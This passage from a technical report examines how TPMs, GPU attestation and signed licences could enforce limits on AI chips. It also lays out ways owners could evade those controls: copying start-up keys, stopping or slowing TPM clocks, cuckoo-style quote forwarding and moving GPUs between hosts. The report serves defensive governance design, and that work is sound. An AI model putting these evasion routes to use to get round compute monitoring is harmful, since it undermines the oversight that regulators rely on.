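| HBM | about 3 TB/s | 730,000 times faster | 8.4 days |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 220,000 times faster | 2.5 days |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 31,000 times faster | 8.6 hours |

A TPM on such a bus could not serve as an interlock. Firmware and integrated TPMs do not use this bus, but they are just as passive.

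There is a similar gap in computing power. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to double-check the work of one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors, or groups of computing units, on a Blackwell chip. That would take roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power, although they say less could be workable. They give the H100's speed as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, and 1/192 of that is about 10¹³. Quantum Computing Report, a trade publication, describes a new TPM called QVault with a 32-bit processor that runs at 80 MHz. If this processor completed one operation per cycle, it would manage 8 × 10⁷ a second, and would need about a day and a half to repeat one second of the multiprocessor's work. The gap would be larger for a Blackwell chip, which is faster than an H100.

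Despite these figures, a small processor could do spot checks, which need much less computing power. Most of an AI chip's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. To check one entry in the result, a processor needs only one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. If each has 16,000 one-byte numbers, the check takes 32 kB of data and about 32,000 operations. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an accelerator runs ten kernels a second, a kernel being a single program such as a matrix multiplication. Checking one random entry from each would take 320 kB/s and 320,000 operations a second, which is well within the limits of both the TPM's bus and an 80 MHz processor.

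Such checks could also be quite effective. If a share f of the entries is wrong, then n random checks will find at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 1% of the entries wrong, 300 checks, or 30 seconds' worth, would find an error about 95% of the time.

A standard TPM still couldn't do this, because only its maker can load the checking program and because the TPM cannot fetch the rows and columns itself. The owner's software would have to supply them, and it could store wrong results in the accelerator and calculate the right answer only for the entry under inspection. Using a processor that reads the accelerator's memory directly would make this kind of cheating harder. Even then, correct multiplication would not be enough for compliance, because somebody also has to establish that the chip performed only the declared operations.

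### The jobs that remain

Although a TPM cannot handle the raw data, it can handle summaries. Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing every kernel an accelerator runs would take about 10 KB/s. At that rate, one TPM's bus could carry the descriptions from about 400 accelerators. This leaves four jobs for the TPM: key holder, signer, counter and witness.

A TPM could hold keys and help set up encrypted connections between accelerators. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, each guarantee processor generates a session key, encrypts it with the public keys of the approved recipients, and sends it to them, so that only approved machines can connect. The TPM could generate and exchange these keys, since this happens only when a cluster forms, but it would be too slow to encrypt the traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about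 3% of the chip's computing power. Faster hardware would have to do this, and the session key would have to leave the TPM to reach it.

The TPM could sign the final FLOP report. It could also count completed blocks of work, which would stop an owner from erasing part of the count by restoring an old backup.

The witness role is perhaps the most promising. One of Petrie and Aarne's methods, which they credit to Yonadav Shavit, takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random times and stores their hashes in secure hardware. At an audit, the developer produces full snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data that explain how the model changed from each snapshot to the next. A TPM could combine any number of these hashes in one register, as it does with measurements during start-up.

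The TPM could not compute those hashes from the accelerator's memory, because an H100 typically has 80 GB, which would take more than five hours to cross the bus. The full FLOP log might not fit in the TPM. Petrie and Aarne put the log's size at about 30 MB for a million sources. STMicroelectronics advertises an extended user memory of 200 kB for its latest TPMs, enough for entries on about 7,000 accelerators. In that case, the server would have to keep the log on disk and give the TPM a hash of it.

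In all four jobs, the TPM relies on something else to produce an accurate number or hash. The quickest option is software running on the server's main processor in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's other software cannot read or alter. Petrie and Aarne think this may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. They doubt it would withstand a sophisticated actor with unrestricted physical access. The owner could also run other software that reports nothing.

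### Other lists of components

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which came out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy, covers seven components: trusted execution environments, monotonic counters, secure meters, secure memory, real-time clocks, tamper-proofing and a secure power source. A TPM provides the counters, a small amount of secure memory, some tamper resistance and a clock that stops when it loses power. It has no meter for the accelerator's work, no protected environment for running third-party programs, and no power source of its own.

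Petrie and Aarne's list for the guarantee processor does not include a power source, although they would use a battery to keep the enclosure's sensors running. An owner who can cut a TPM's power can stop its clock, so a time limit such as "this licence lasts 90 days" also needs either a battery or a trusted date from outside.

Other proposals need fewer parts because they aim for less. For the offline licensing that CNAS describes, a TPM could store how much of the licence is left, but the design also needs a meter and a way to slow or stop the chip. A 2024 proposal from RAND, a US research organisation, would limit how many accelerators can work together. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar arrangement, in which only certain accelerators hold the keys to decrypt one another's data. This arrangement needs fast encryption hardware and well-protected keys, which a TPM could help with, but nobody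 has to interpret the workload.

A TPM can do part of what each of these proposals requires. But each also needs a component physically tied to the accelerator to measure its work, encrypt its traffic or stop it, and a TPM doesn't provide one.

### Quantum-safe TPMs

Most TPMs sign with RSA or elliptic-curve keys. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key, which the owner gives to every verifier. An attacker could then forge reports without opening the chip or the enclosure. Accelerators bought now may stay in use for years, and a treaty might rely on their signed records for even longer.

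The two quantum-resistant algorithms in the March 2026 standard are ML-DSA, for signatures, and ML-KEM, for exchanging keys. In August, the Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) explained what buyers should look for in post-quantum cryptography (PQC). A "PQC-ready" TPM meets version 1.07 of the group's profile for PC TPMs, which specifies which of the new commands and settings are mandatory. A "PQC-upgradable" TPM does not meet the profile yet, but its owner can upgrade it securely in the field. The upgrade process must itself be quantum-safe, or an attacker could forge an update and take over the chip. The group was still preparing its certification programme for such TPMs in August.

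NVIDIA was among almost 90 contributors to the profile, according to Poireault (2026), in *New Guidance Helps Businesses Verify Quantum-Safe Hardware Claims*.

Manufacturers began by adding quantum-safe protection for firmware updates. In 2022, Infineon's *Future-proof security solution* announced the first TPM with this protection. STMicroelectronics' *FIPS 140-3認証取得済みTPM*, a Japanese product page, describes similar protection for the ST33KTPM and says updates could add ML-KEM and ML-DSA to existing chips.

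TPMs with the new algorithms built in are just arriving. In September 2026, SEALSQ (2026) said that its QVault was "on track to be the first shipping" TPM to implement them in silicon. SEALSQ's *QVault TPM* gives November 2026 as the planned date for samples and general availability, with certification still under way. Infineon has a competing chip, the SLB9678. *wolfTPM Now Supports the Infineon SLB9678 with Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) reports a live demonstration in California in which the chip produced ML-DSA signatures and rejected a tampered one. For a data centre under construction in December 2026, it is safer to assume an upgradable TPM.

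An AI company could also run a quantum-safe TPM as firmware. *Bringing Post-Quantum TPM 2.0 to the NVIDIA Jetson Orin with wolfTPM* (Ishikiriyama, November 2026) describes one that runs in a protected area of the Jetson Orin, NVIDIA's small AI computer for robots and other devices. This TPM shares a chip with the AI hardware, as a guarantee processor might. But the Jetson is not a data-centre accelerator, and a firmware TPM lacks the dedicated tamper-resistant hardware of a discrete one.

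A TPM with new signature algorithms is still vulnerable if its identity depends on old ones. According to Quantum Computing Report, the QVault ships with endorsement keys and certificates that use RSA and elliptic curves. An attacker with a quantum computer could calculate the private endorsement key, pass credential activation without the TPM, and obtain a certificate for an attestation key held in ordinary software, even if that attestation key used ML-DSA. A regulator should therefore require quantum-safe algorithms for the endorsement key and for every certificate used to verify it.

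The rest of the server also needs post-quantum cryptography (PQC). The Trusted Computing Group cautions that a PQC-ready TPM does not make the whole platform ready. For example, if the accelerator checks its firmware with an RSA signature, an attacker with a powerful enough quantum computer could forge that signature and load different firmware, however strong the TPM's keys are.

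## How could a TPM enforce a licence, a usage limit or a joint decision?

A regulator could write a licence for an AI chip as conditions under which a TPM releases a key that the chip needs. But once the TPM releases the key, anyone who can read it can copy it. To avoid this, the chip itself has to check the TPM's responses, which requires help from its manufacturer.

### Conditions on a key

The Trusted Computing Group calls TPM 2.0's system of conditions enhanced authorization. The creator of a key gives it a policy, which can require that:

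- the PCRs hold particular values;
- a value stored in the TPM is equal to, above or below some number;
- a named outside party has signed an approval;
- the TPM's clock or its count of restarts is within a given range;
- the request is for one particular command, such as signing.

However long the policy is, the TPM stores it as a single hash. Software that wants to use the key presents the conditions one at a time, and the TPM keeps a running hash that begins at zero. When a condition holds, the TPM updates the running hash by the same rule that it uses for PCRs:

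D_new = H(D_old || condition)

The TPM returns an error if a condition fails, though it checks a few conditions, such as the type of command, only at the end. Finally, it compares the running hash with the stored policy. They match only if the software has presented the right conditions in the right order. Such a chain combines conditions with AND, so all of them must hold.

To join conditions by OR, the creator computes a hash for each alternative and then hashes the results together. For "(A and B) or (C and D)", the policy is H(D_AB || D_CD). Software that satisfies A and B gives the TPM a list of both hashes. The TPM confirms that its running hash is on the list and replaces it with the hash of the whole list. Software that satisfied C and D would produce the same value. A list holds at most eight hashes, but each can be the hash of another list, so two levels allow up to 64 alternatives.

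The software has to satisfy the whole policy each time it uses the key. Nobody can edit an existing key's policy, because a remote party relying on the key could not otherwise tell whether a version with weaker conditions existed. A creator who expects the rules to change has to provide for that in the original policy.

### Counters

An owner cannot lower a TPM counter without a physical attack. Deleting a used-up counter and creating a new one does not reset the count, because the TPM starts the new counter above any value the old one reached. A regulator who wants to allow 100 uses therefore has to read the counter's starting value and set the limit 100 above it.

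A condition such as "the counter is below 100" only checks the counter, so something else has to raise it. The standard also defines a PIN Pass index, which stores a count and a limit. The TPM raises the count whenever software uses the index's password to satisfy a policy. Once the count reaches the limit, the password stops working until someone with write permission for the index changes one of the two numbers. The standard's suggested use is rationing access to a decryption key for protected content, which is close to what a chip licence needs. For a licence, only the regulator should have write permission.

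### The clock

The TPM's clock counts milliseconds and advances only while the TPM has power. Software with the right authorisation can set it forward, but setting it back requires clearing the TPM for a new owner, which also destroys the old owner's keys.

Suppose a licence expires on 1 March and the owner switches the server off for all of February. When the server starts again, its clock is four weeks behind, and the owner has no reason to correct it. The owner can also slow the clock, by up to about a third in the worst case, so a 90-day licence might last around four months even on a machine that never loses power.

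To reduce wear on its memory, a TPM may save its clock's time as rarely as once every 70 minutes. An owner who cuts the power just before each save can therefore make the clock repeat the same period indefinitely. The standard's remedy is to limit restarts as well as time, for example by allowing access for 20 minutes or two reboots, whichever comes first.

An embargo ("this key works only after 1 March") is weaker still, because the owner can set the clock forward. If the calendar date matters, the regulator should sign a fresh approval that includes a random number from the TPM. Otherwise, licensing a number of starts or an amount of work is safer.

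### A licence for 100 starts

Suppose an accelerator starts only when it receives a secret start-up key. The factory seals this key in the server's TPM, which releases it only when the machine meets at least one rule the regulator has signed for it. The first licence is a signed rule requiring that the PCRs match the approved software and that the counter is below 100. For simplicity, assume the counter started near zero.

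A normal start goes like this:

1. The server starts, and measured boot leaves the approved values in the PCRs.
2. The approved start-up program raises the counter from 41 to 42.
3. The program presents the PCR condition. The TPM adds it to the running hash.
4. The program presents the counter condition. The TPM finds that 42 is below 100 and adds this condition too.
5. The program presents the regulator's signature. The TPM checks that it covers the running hash, which it then replaces with a hash of the regulator's key and a label for this machine.
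6. The result matches the policy, so the TPM releases the start-up key.
7. The program passes the key to the accelerator and extends a PCR, so that no later program can obtain the key before the next restart.

The program has to raise the counter before it requests the key. If it did so afterwards, the owner could cut the power between the two steps and get a start that the counter didn't record. Without the label, one licence would work on every server with the same software and counter settings.

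| | Normal start | Expired licence | After renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter before the start | 41 | 99 | 100 |
| Counter after step 2 | 42 | 100 | 101 |
| Limit in the licence | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Is the counter below the limit? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | The TPM releases the key | The accelerator stays locked | The TPM releases the key |

If an owner changes the limit in the rule from 100 to 1,000, the running hash changes, and the regulator's signature does not cover the new hash.

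To renew the licence, the owner sends the regulator a counter reading signed by the TPM and any reports the licence requires. The regulator then signs a rule with a limit of 200. It can send the rule by email, and nothing in the TPM has to change. A software update works the same way, with new PCR values in a new rule.

The old rule stays valid until the counter reaches its limit. If the regulator discovers a flaw in the approved software, it cannot withdraw its approval immediately, and the owner may have dozens of starts left. Smaller allowances would shorten the wait but require more frequent renewals.

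### The key can be copied

Once the start-up key is in the server's main memory, an owner can read it by exploiting a bug in the approved software or by tapping the connection to the accelerator. Reading it once is enough to let the owner unlock that accelerator at any time afterwards, with any software and without a licence. If the manufacturer had put the same key in every accelerator, one copy would unlock them all.

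Even if nothing is copied, the design limits only the number of starts, and a single start can begin a training run that lasts for months.

TPM 2.0 has a command that would help prevent copying of the key by sending it directly to another component, such as an encrypting disk controller or a network adapter, over a separate channel. The key then never passes through main memory. The standard leaves the design and protection of this channel to the manufacturer, and an accelerator would need one built in. Even with such a channel, the accelerator could do unlimited work after one successful start.

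### An accelerator that demands an answer

A better repair is to keep the key inside the TPM. The TPM holds a signing key under the licence policy, and the accelerator holds the matching public key:

1. The accelerator generates a random number and waits.
2. Software on the server passes the number to the TPM with the licence.
3. The TPM checks the policy, raises the count in a PIN Pass index, and signs the number.
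4. The accelerator checks the signature and runs for a fixed amount of work, such as an hour's worth.
5. When it has done that work, it generates a new random number and repeats the process.

The random number is a nonce, used only once, so the owner gains nothing by reusing an old answer. The licence also limits hours of computing instead of the number of starts, so 100 answers allow 100 hours of work. The regulator can renew the licence by signing a command that raises the limit in the index.

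The accelerator itself needs code to generate the number, check the signature, measure its own work and stop. If a program on the server did these jobs, the owner could delete it. An outside team can't add the code to an existing accelerator, because accelerators with secure boot run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Petrie and Aarne expect such firmware changes to need substantial help from chip designers, though not necessarily from the main designer, because several companies make components for each accelerator.

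A cruder version would act on the whole server. The 2019 edition of the TPM standard added an authenticated countdown timer, which counts down in seconds while the TPM has power. Somebody has to supply a signed "deferral ticket" before it reaches zero, and the policy can require tickets from several parties. If none arrives, the TPM triggers an event chosen by the server's manufacturer, typically a restart. A regulator could issue a ticket each week to compliant owners. But a restart sets the timer to zero without triggering anything, and the server's firmware then controls whether the timer is set again and whose tickets are accepted. This option therefore depends on the manufacturer, and on firmware that will not continue without the regulator's approval.

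### Licensing without a TPM

If the accelerator has to do this much of the enforcement itself, it may not need the TPM. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes putting the entire licence check in the accelerator's own firmware. Each licence names one chip, has its own number, and allows a fixed count of clock cycles. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in about six days.

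After secure boot, the firmware checks that the licence is for this chip, that the licence number is higher than any earlier one, that the allowance is sensible, and that the regulator's signature is valid. It then records the number, adds the allowance to a meter, and lets the chip run. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If the chip loses power, the owner loses the rest of the allowance.

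Petrie measures use in clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use. They don't show what the chip was doing, but a licence that only switches a chip on or off doesn't require that information. An owner might tamper with the meter, so Petrie suggests taking several readings and cancelling the remaining allowance if the readings don't match. The firmware should also tie its checks to operations that the chip performs often and that are hard to disable.

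The hardest part of enforcing a licence is remembering which ones the owner has already used. An owner can rewrite ordinary flash memory, or restore an old copy of it. Petrie would prefer to use eFuses, which a chip can blow but not restore, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them to spare. If each licence used one fuse, a chip with 100 to spare and a five-year working life would need licences that lasted about 18 days. A TPM's 64-bit counter would remove this constraint, and is probably the most useful thing a TPM could add to Petrie's design.

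For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes a fallback. At each start, the chip generates a request containing random data, the owner sends it to the regulator, and the regulator signs it. This exchange is almost the same as the one between the accelerator and the TPM, with the regulator's server in place of the TPM. The server is safer because the owner cannot open it, but every start requires a message to the regulator and back, whereas a TPM could answer inside a data centre with no outside connection.

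Petrie estimated that developing a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. NVIDIA's public description of the H100 suggests that the chip already has the necessary secure boot, protection against old firmware, and some secure memory, but doesn't specify how much of that memory is free. The scheme is vulnerable to physical attacks, though Petrie hopes these would need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A software flaw could be worse, because owners could keep using a flawed firmware release until each chip received an update that blocked it.

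Owners could also stockpile licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that, before granting more licences, the regulator ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its earlier ones. The signed counter reading in the TPM design serves the same purpose.

### Requiring several signatures

If a single regulator signs the licences, one government controls the chips, and so does anyone who steals the regulator's private key. Petrie suggests that each licence could instead need signatures from several regulators, or from some fraction of them, such as two-thirds. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that licensing could support international cooperation on safety standards, where shared control would be very important.

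A TPM policy can express a vote as a list of the combinations of signatures that would be enough. If two of three parties must sign, the policy is "(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)". The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parties, but the lists can be nested.

| Signatures required | Alternatives | Levels of OR lists |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 of 15 | 3,003 | 4 |

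The software has to satisfy only one alternative, so even the last case takes just ten signatures and four lists.

The parties could use the same method to change the rules. The key's policy would refer to a slot in the TPM's memory that holds the current rule, and the slot's own policy would require two of the three parties to approve any change. Each approving party would sign the exact command that writes the new rule, together with a random number from the TPM, so that nobody could reuse an old approval. Writing a new rule cancels the old one, which fixes the problem of old approvals remaining valid in the licence for 100 starts.

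Petrie and Aarne want different kinds of update to need different approvals, and want the parties to be able to change the approval rules. A TPM could do both. For example, renewing a licence might need one signature and approving new software two. A second slot could hold the rule for changing the approval rules in the first. The TPM's maker would still control the TPM's own firmware.

The parties can't force a decision on an unwilling owner. The owner controls every message that reaches the TPM, and can withhold a new rule that would stop the chips. The parties can reliably stop the chips only by refusing to renew a licence when it expires, so they have to accept that the chips will stop if they can't agree. If renewal must be unanimous, any one party can shut down everybody's chips. If renewal takes two of three parties, no single party can stop the chips or keep them running.

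### Approving a small program instead of a whole system

The PCR condition in these designs covers the server's whole operating system, so the regulator would have to approve every update and trust millions of lines of code.

McCune, Parno and colleagues (2008), in *Flicker*, showed how to reduce the trusted code to a small program plus as few as 250 additional lines. Flicker uses late launch, which is how AMD and Intel processors begin a second chain of measurements without a restart. On an AMD processor, it works as follows:

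1. Flicker pauses the operating system and idles all but one of the processor's cores.
2. A special instruction points the processor to a block of at most 64 KB of memory that contains the small program.
3. The processor stops other devices from accessing that block, and turns off interrupts and debugging tools so that no other software can regain control.
4. The processor has the TPM reset PCR 17 to zero, and sends it the block to measure into that register.
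5. The program runs, erases its secrets and returns control to the operating system.

A restart sets PCR 17 to a different starting value, so only late launch can produce the approved one. A regulator could therefore tie the licence key to PCR 17 alone, inspect one small program, and leave its approval in place while the owner updated everything else. McCune and colleagues note that launching the Xen hypervisor instead, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine, would add almost 50,000 lines of trusted code.

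McCune and colleagues designed Flicker to withstand an attacker who controls the operating system, opens the case or attaches a hardware debugger, but not one who can monitor the fast connection between the processor and its memory, which a data-centre owner might be able to do. Flicker is also unsuitable for continuous metering, because the rest of the server's software has to pause while the small program runs. It would work better for an occasional licence check.

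### Counting for many chips

TPM 1.2 chips had to store only four counters, and once software had incremented one, it could not increment the others until the next restart. *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects using a TPM* (Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006) described two ways to provide a very large number of counters with one TPM and no trusted operating system.

The first method works with an unmodified TPM 1.2 and keeps a log, but in the worst case, reading or raising a counter can take arbitrarily long. The second method required some simple new TPM functions. It arranges the counters in a hash tree, in which each hash covers the ones below it. The work grows only with the logarithm of the number of counters, so a million counters would need about 20 levels.

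Sarmenta and colleagues used these counters to design count-limited objects, which are keys or data that a TPM will use only a set number of times. TPM 2.0's PIN Pass index now supports the simplest kind, a key with a limited number of uses. Another kind can move between TPMs while the number of usable copies stays fixed. If licences worked this way, a data centre could replace a failed server and transfer its licence without contacting the regulator.

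Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues take a less strict approach in *Offline Count-Limited Certificates*. Their certificates also have conditions that depend on counters, but the protocol guarantees only that somebody will detect a violation, not that it will prevent one. That could be enough to deter a company that cheats only when it expects to get away with it.

TrInc, a later system that Levin and colleagues presented in 2009, addresses a related problem with little more than a counter and a key. It attaches a counter value to each signed message and never uses that value again. An AI company with such a device could not send two governments different compute reports that were both numbered 57.

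Memoir, presented by Parno and colleagues in 2011, protects a program's saved data from an owner who restores an old copy. A simple counter can do this, but if the power fails after the program raises the counter and before it saves its data, the two no longer match and an honest owner is locked out. Memoir stores a short summary of the program's past requests in protected memory, and after a crash it lets the program repeat a request only when that is safe. It also reduces the number of writes to that memory.

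### Slow signatures and worn memory

A TPM's speed limits how often an accelerator can request an answer. McCune and colleagues acknowledged that the hardware of 2008 had high overhead, and in related work they proposed hardware changes that could improve performance by up to six orders of magnitude. Hourly licence checks don't need nearly that much improvement. If a TPM took one second to check a licence and sign an answer, serving eight accelerators once an hour would keep it busy for eight seconds an hour. If each of the eight requested an answer every ten seconds, the TPM would be busy 80% of the time.

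Memory wear limits how finely a TPM can count. An ordinary counter writes to non-volatile memory every time it goes up, and frequent writes wear the memory out. A TPM may therefore reject updates that come too quickly, so the software has to try again later.

TPM 2.0 also has a hybrid counter, which keeps its current value in working memory and only occasionally saves it to non-volatile memory. A counter that goes up once a second reaches about 31.5 million in a year, but if the TPM saves every 4,096th value, it writes to non-volatile memory only about 7,700 times.

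After a sudden power cut, the TPM has no record of how far the hybrid counter had advanced since the last save, so it skips to the highest value the counter could have reached. If the last saved value was 40,960, the counter resumes at 45,055. The owner cannot gain anything by cutting the power, but an honest owner could lose up to 68 minutes of licensed time in every power cut.

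## Does a genuine TPM signature show which machine and which AI chip it speaks for?

The licence checks and signed counts described so far assume that the TPM is in the same server as the AI chips they cover, but a quote does not show this. The endorsement certificate identifies a genuine TPM, and the PCR values identify the software that some machine started, but nothing in the signature identifies the circuit board the TPM is attached to. Even a TPM on the right board records only how the host computer started, while the AI accelerators run their own firmware and have their own keys.

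### The cuckoo attack

Suppose a regulator sends a nonce to server B, which is running an unreported training job. Software on B forwards the nonce to server A, which has started the approved software. A's TPM signs a quote, and B returns it as its own. The certificate is genuine, the nonce is fresh and the PCR values are correct, so the regulator accepts the quote.

*Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) named this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that swaps other birds' eggs for its own. In its example, Alice wants to know whether her PC is safe to use. Malware on the PC forwards her questions to a distant machine that the attacker owns, and she trusts the infected PC because of the other machine's answers.

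Parno uses formal logic to find the faulty assumption. Alice trusts a TPM if it sits in a physically secure computer, and distrusts it if it doesn't. She knows that her own PC is physically secure. She also has to accept the PC's own claim about which TPM it contains:

CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c)

In words, if computer c reports that it contains TPM t, then it does. When the malware reports this about the attacker's TPM, the logic implies that the TPM is in both Alice's secure PC and the attacker's insecure machine, so she must both trust and distrust it. Parno proposes accepting the claim only from a trusted person or over a wire that runs directly to the TPM.

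A regulator is worse off than Alice because the party under inspection controls the server being checked, whereas Alice can at least look after her own PC. The server's owner also doesn't have to break into any TPM, since server A can be an ordinary machine that follows every rule.

A verifier can prevent one TPM from attesting for a thousand servers by requiring a different key from each. To fake the servers, the owner then needs a thousand substitute machines. Each has to start the same firmware and software as a real server to produce the approved PCR values, but it needs no accelerators, which account for most of an AI server's price.

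### Tying a TPM to a machine

One remedy is a certificate from a trusted third party that links a TPM to a particular machine. The Trusted Computing Group has standardised this as the platform certificate, in which the server's manufacturer signs a statement linking the TPM's endorsement certificate to the server's make, model and serial number. The certificate can also list the server's components. Parno objected that a third-party certificate only moves the problem to the third party, which must find out which TPM is in which machine. A manufacturer can do that easily on the assembly line, so the objection is weaker for new servers than for old ones.

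A regulator could also keep a register of endorsement keys, compiled at the factory or at the point of sale, and expect a report from every key on it. This would catch an owner who left some servers unreported. It would also expose stand-ins bought elsewhere, because their keys would not be on the register.

Certificates and registers record where the TPM was when somebody made the entry. Many server boards take the TPM as a small plug-in module, so an owner could move a registered TPM to a stand-in server and use the original server for unreported work. The TPM would keep reporting under the original server's name. A firmware or integrated TPM is harder to separate from its machine because the owner would have to move the main processor too, but the owner could still move the accelerators elsewhere.

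Another idea is to time the response, since forwarding a message takes longer than answering it locally. TPMs are far too slow for this. Parno reported that TPMs took half a second or more to identify themselves, and that the time varied considerably even on a single chip. Sending a message through optical fibre to a building one kilometre away and back adds only about 10 microseconds, one fifty-thousandth of half a second. A newer TPM that signed in a twentieth of a second would still take 5,000 times as long as the extra trip.

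Cutting the server off from the network would not be enough either, because an attacker who had extracted the key from one TPM could copy it into the server's own software, which could then answer without a network connection.

The remaining solutions require someone to visit the machine. Parno considered printing a hash of the TPM's key on the computer's case, as a barcode or text, so that a visitor could compare it with the key in the quote. A dishonest owner could replace the label, a problem Parno noted with public kiosks. Parno thought a special port wired straight to the TPM would be the most secure option but was unlikely to appear soon, because manufacturers would have to agree on a new connector. Existing ports such as USB don't work, because the computer's software controls the path from the port to the TPM.

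An inspector can also open the case and check that the TPM is on the board and that nobody has altered the wiring. Inspectors wouldn't have to open every server, because a random sample of a few hundred would probably include a wrong TPM even if only a small share of the servers had one. But the owner could swap modules as soon as the inspector left, so the inspector would need to leave seals or an enclosure that would show later tampering.

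### How an NVIDIA GPU attests itself

Even a TPM sealed to its board would not identify the accelerators. A typical AI server has eight, and its owner can move them all to another host without changing the TPM's key.

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs since the H100 can identify themselves. NVIDIA developed this feature for confidential computing, in which a customer rents a GPU from a cloud company without letting that company read the customer's data. The process resembles TPM attestation:

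1. During manufacture, NVIDIA gives each GPU its own private key, stored in fuses on the chip, and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the GPU starts, hardware on the chip checks the signature on its firmware, and the chip records measurements of what it loads.
3. The driver, which is the host software that operates the GPU, opens an encrypted session with the chip and passes on the verifier's nonce. They communicate using SPDM, an industry standard by which the components of a computer authenticate one another.
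4. The GPU returns a signed report that contains the nonce and the measurements of its firmware and settings.
5. The verifier follows the certificates back to NVIDIA, checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked them, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

The GPU's key is inside the chip that does the AI computing, so an owner can't unplug it from the accelerator. In this respect, the GPU's report is better evidence about an AI chip than any quote from the server's TPM.

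However, the report covers the GPU's firmware and configuration, but not the programs that customers run on it. It doesn't include a FLOP count or identify which model the chip trained. A verifier also has to trust NVIDIA to certify the keys and to say which firmware is acceptable. That suits a cloud customer who has already chosen NVIDIA's hardware, but a foreign government might want to inspect the firmware first.

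### Combining the host's evidence with the GPU's

A regulator could ask for a TPM quote and eight GPU reports, all with the same nonce. The nonce would show that all nine signatures were recent, but the quote could come from one server and the GPU reports from another.

The approved host software can connect them. It collects the GPU reports, R₁ to R₈, and requests a TPM quote in which the regulator's nonce, N, is replaced by

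H(N || R₁ || … || R₈)

The regulator repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches the value in the quote. If the PCRs show the approved software, and that software sends work only through its encrypted sessions with those eight GPUs, the regulator knows which chips received the work. An owner could still forward the sessions to GPUs in another machine, but those GPUs would do the work under their own identities.

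Cloud companies usually combine the GPU's report with evidence from a trusted execution environment in the main processor, rather than with a TPM quote. The customer's software runs in this protected area, checks the GPU, and only then sends it data. The order matters more than the type of signature, because a customer who checks the GPU after sending data may already have exposed it.

This protects a customer who wants to know that a particular job went to a genuine GPU. A regulator also wants to know what the GPU did the rest of the time. Between two reports, the owner could move the GPU to an unapproved host, train a model there, and return it before the next request. The approved software would have no record of the training because it ran on a different host.

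To prevent this, the GPU would have to work only with its assigned host. NVIDIA could write firmware that stored the public key of one server's TPM and ran only while that TPM kept answering the GPU's challenges, as in the licensing design. To move the GPU to another server, the owner would then have to move the TPM too. This would complicate repairs, because replacing a failed main board would mean pairing eight expensive chips with a new TPM, and somebody other than the owner would have to authorise the change.

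### What remains unmeasured

An AI server contains many small computers besides the main processor and the GPUs. The table shows where evidence about each part would come from.

| Part of the server | Evidence available |
|---|---|
| Host firmware, boot loader and kernel | The TPM's PCRs |
| GPU firmware and settings | The GPU's own report |
| Switches that connect the GPUs | Their own reports on some NVIDIA systems, if the verifier asks for them |
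| Management controller | Outside the host's chain of measurements; it needs its own attestation |
| Network adapters and disk drives | PCRs cover drivers they supply to the host at start-up; their internal firmware needs device attestation |
| Training program on the host | PCRs, if the administrator has extended the kernel's measurement policy to cover it |
| Programs running on the GPU | None in the TPM's quote or the GPU's report |
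| Contents of memory after start-up | None |
| Wiring and power supply | None |

The management controller deserves particular attention because it is a second computer that can restart the server and often update its firmware. A regulator who left it out would be trusting it with that control over the server.

In *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), the firmware security company Eclypsium, working with NVIDIA, showed that an attacker who breaks into the hardware and firmware beneath a model could change how the model reasons, and that traditional security controls would not detect this. Those controls differ from attestation, so the demonstration doesn't settle which components a TPM quote or a GPU report would miss.

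*AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of Toronto reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in a GPU's memory. The GPU's report would not change, because it measures firmware as the chip loads it, not the model's weights. An AI company is unlikely to ruin its own model this way, but a FLOP count held in unprotected memory would be vulnerable to the same sort of change.

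### A location tag is not a measurement of place

Location is a useful test case for these ideas because it is what governments currently most want to check about AI chips. Export controls depend on where a chip is, and a smuggler can violate them just by moving it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a TPM-based method over a decade ago. Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud*, were working on a problem of cloud customers, whose data might move to a server in a country with different privacy laws. Ordinary ways of locating a server were insecure and hard to automate. NIST and several companies, including Intel, therefore built a proof of concept in three stages:

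1. The cloud attests each server and starts its hypervisor only in a known state.
2. Customers' work can move between servers, but only to others of the same kind that have passed attestation.
3. The cloud also checks each server's location tag and keeps the work inside the permitted area.

The tag is data that the organisation writes into the TPM, alongside information that identifies the machine, when it sets up the server. Management software later reads the tag to "confirm the location of the host", in the words of Bartock and colleagues.

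The software confirms only that the tag still has the value somebody gave it. A TPM has no sensor that could detect where it is. If an administrator writes "Malaysia" into a TPM and someone then ships the server to Shenzhen, the tag still reads "Malaysia", with a valid signature. This doesn't matter much in NIST's scenario, where the organisation runs the servers honestly and wants to stop its software from sending data to the wrong one, but it matters a great deal when the organisation that writes the tag is also the suspected smuggler.

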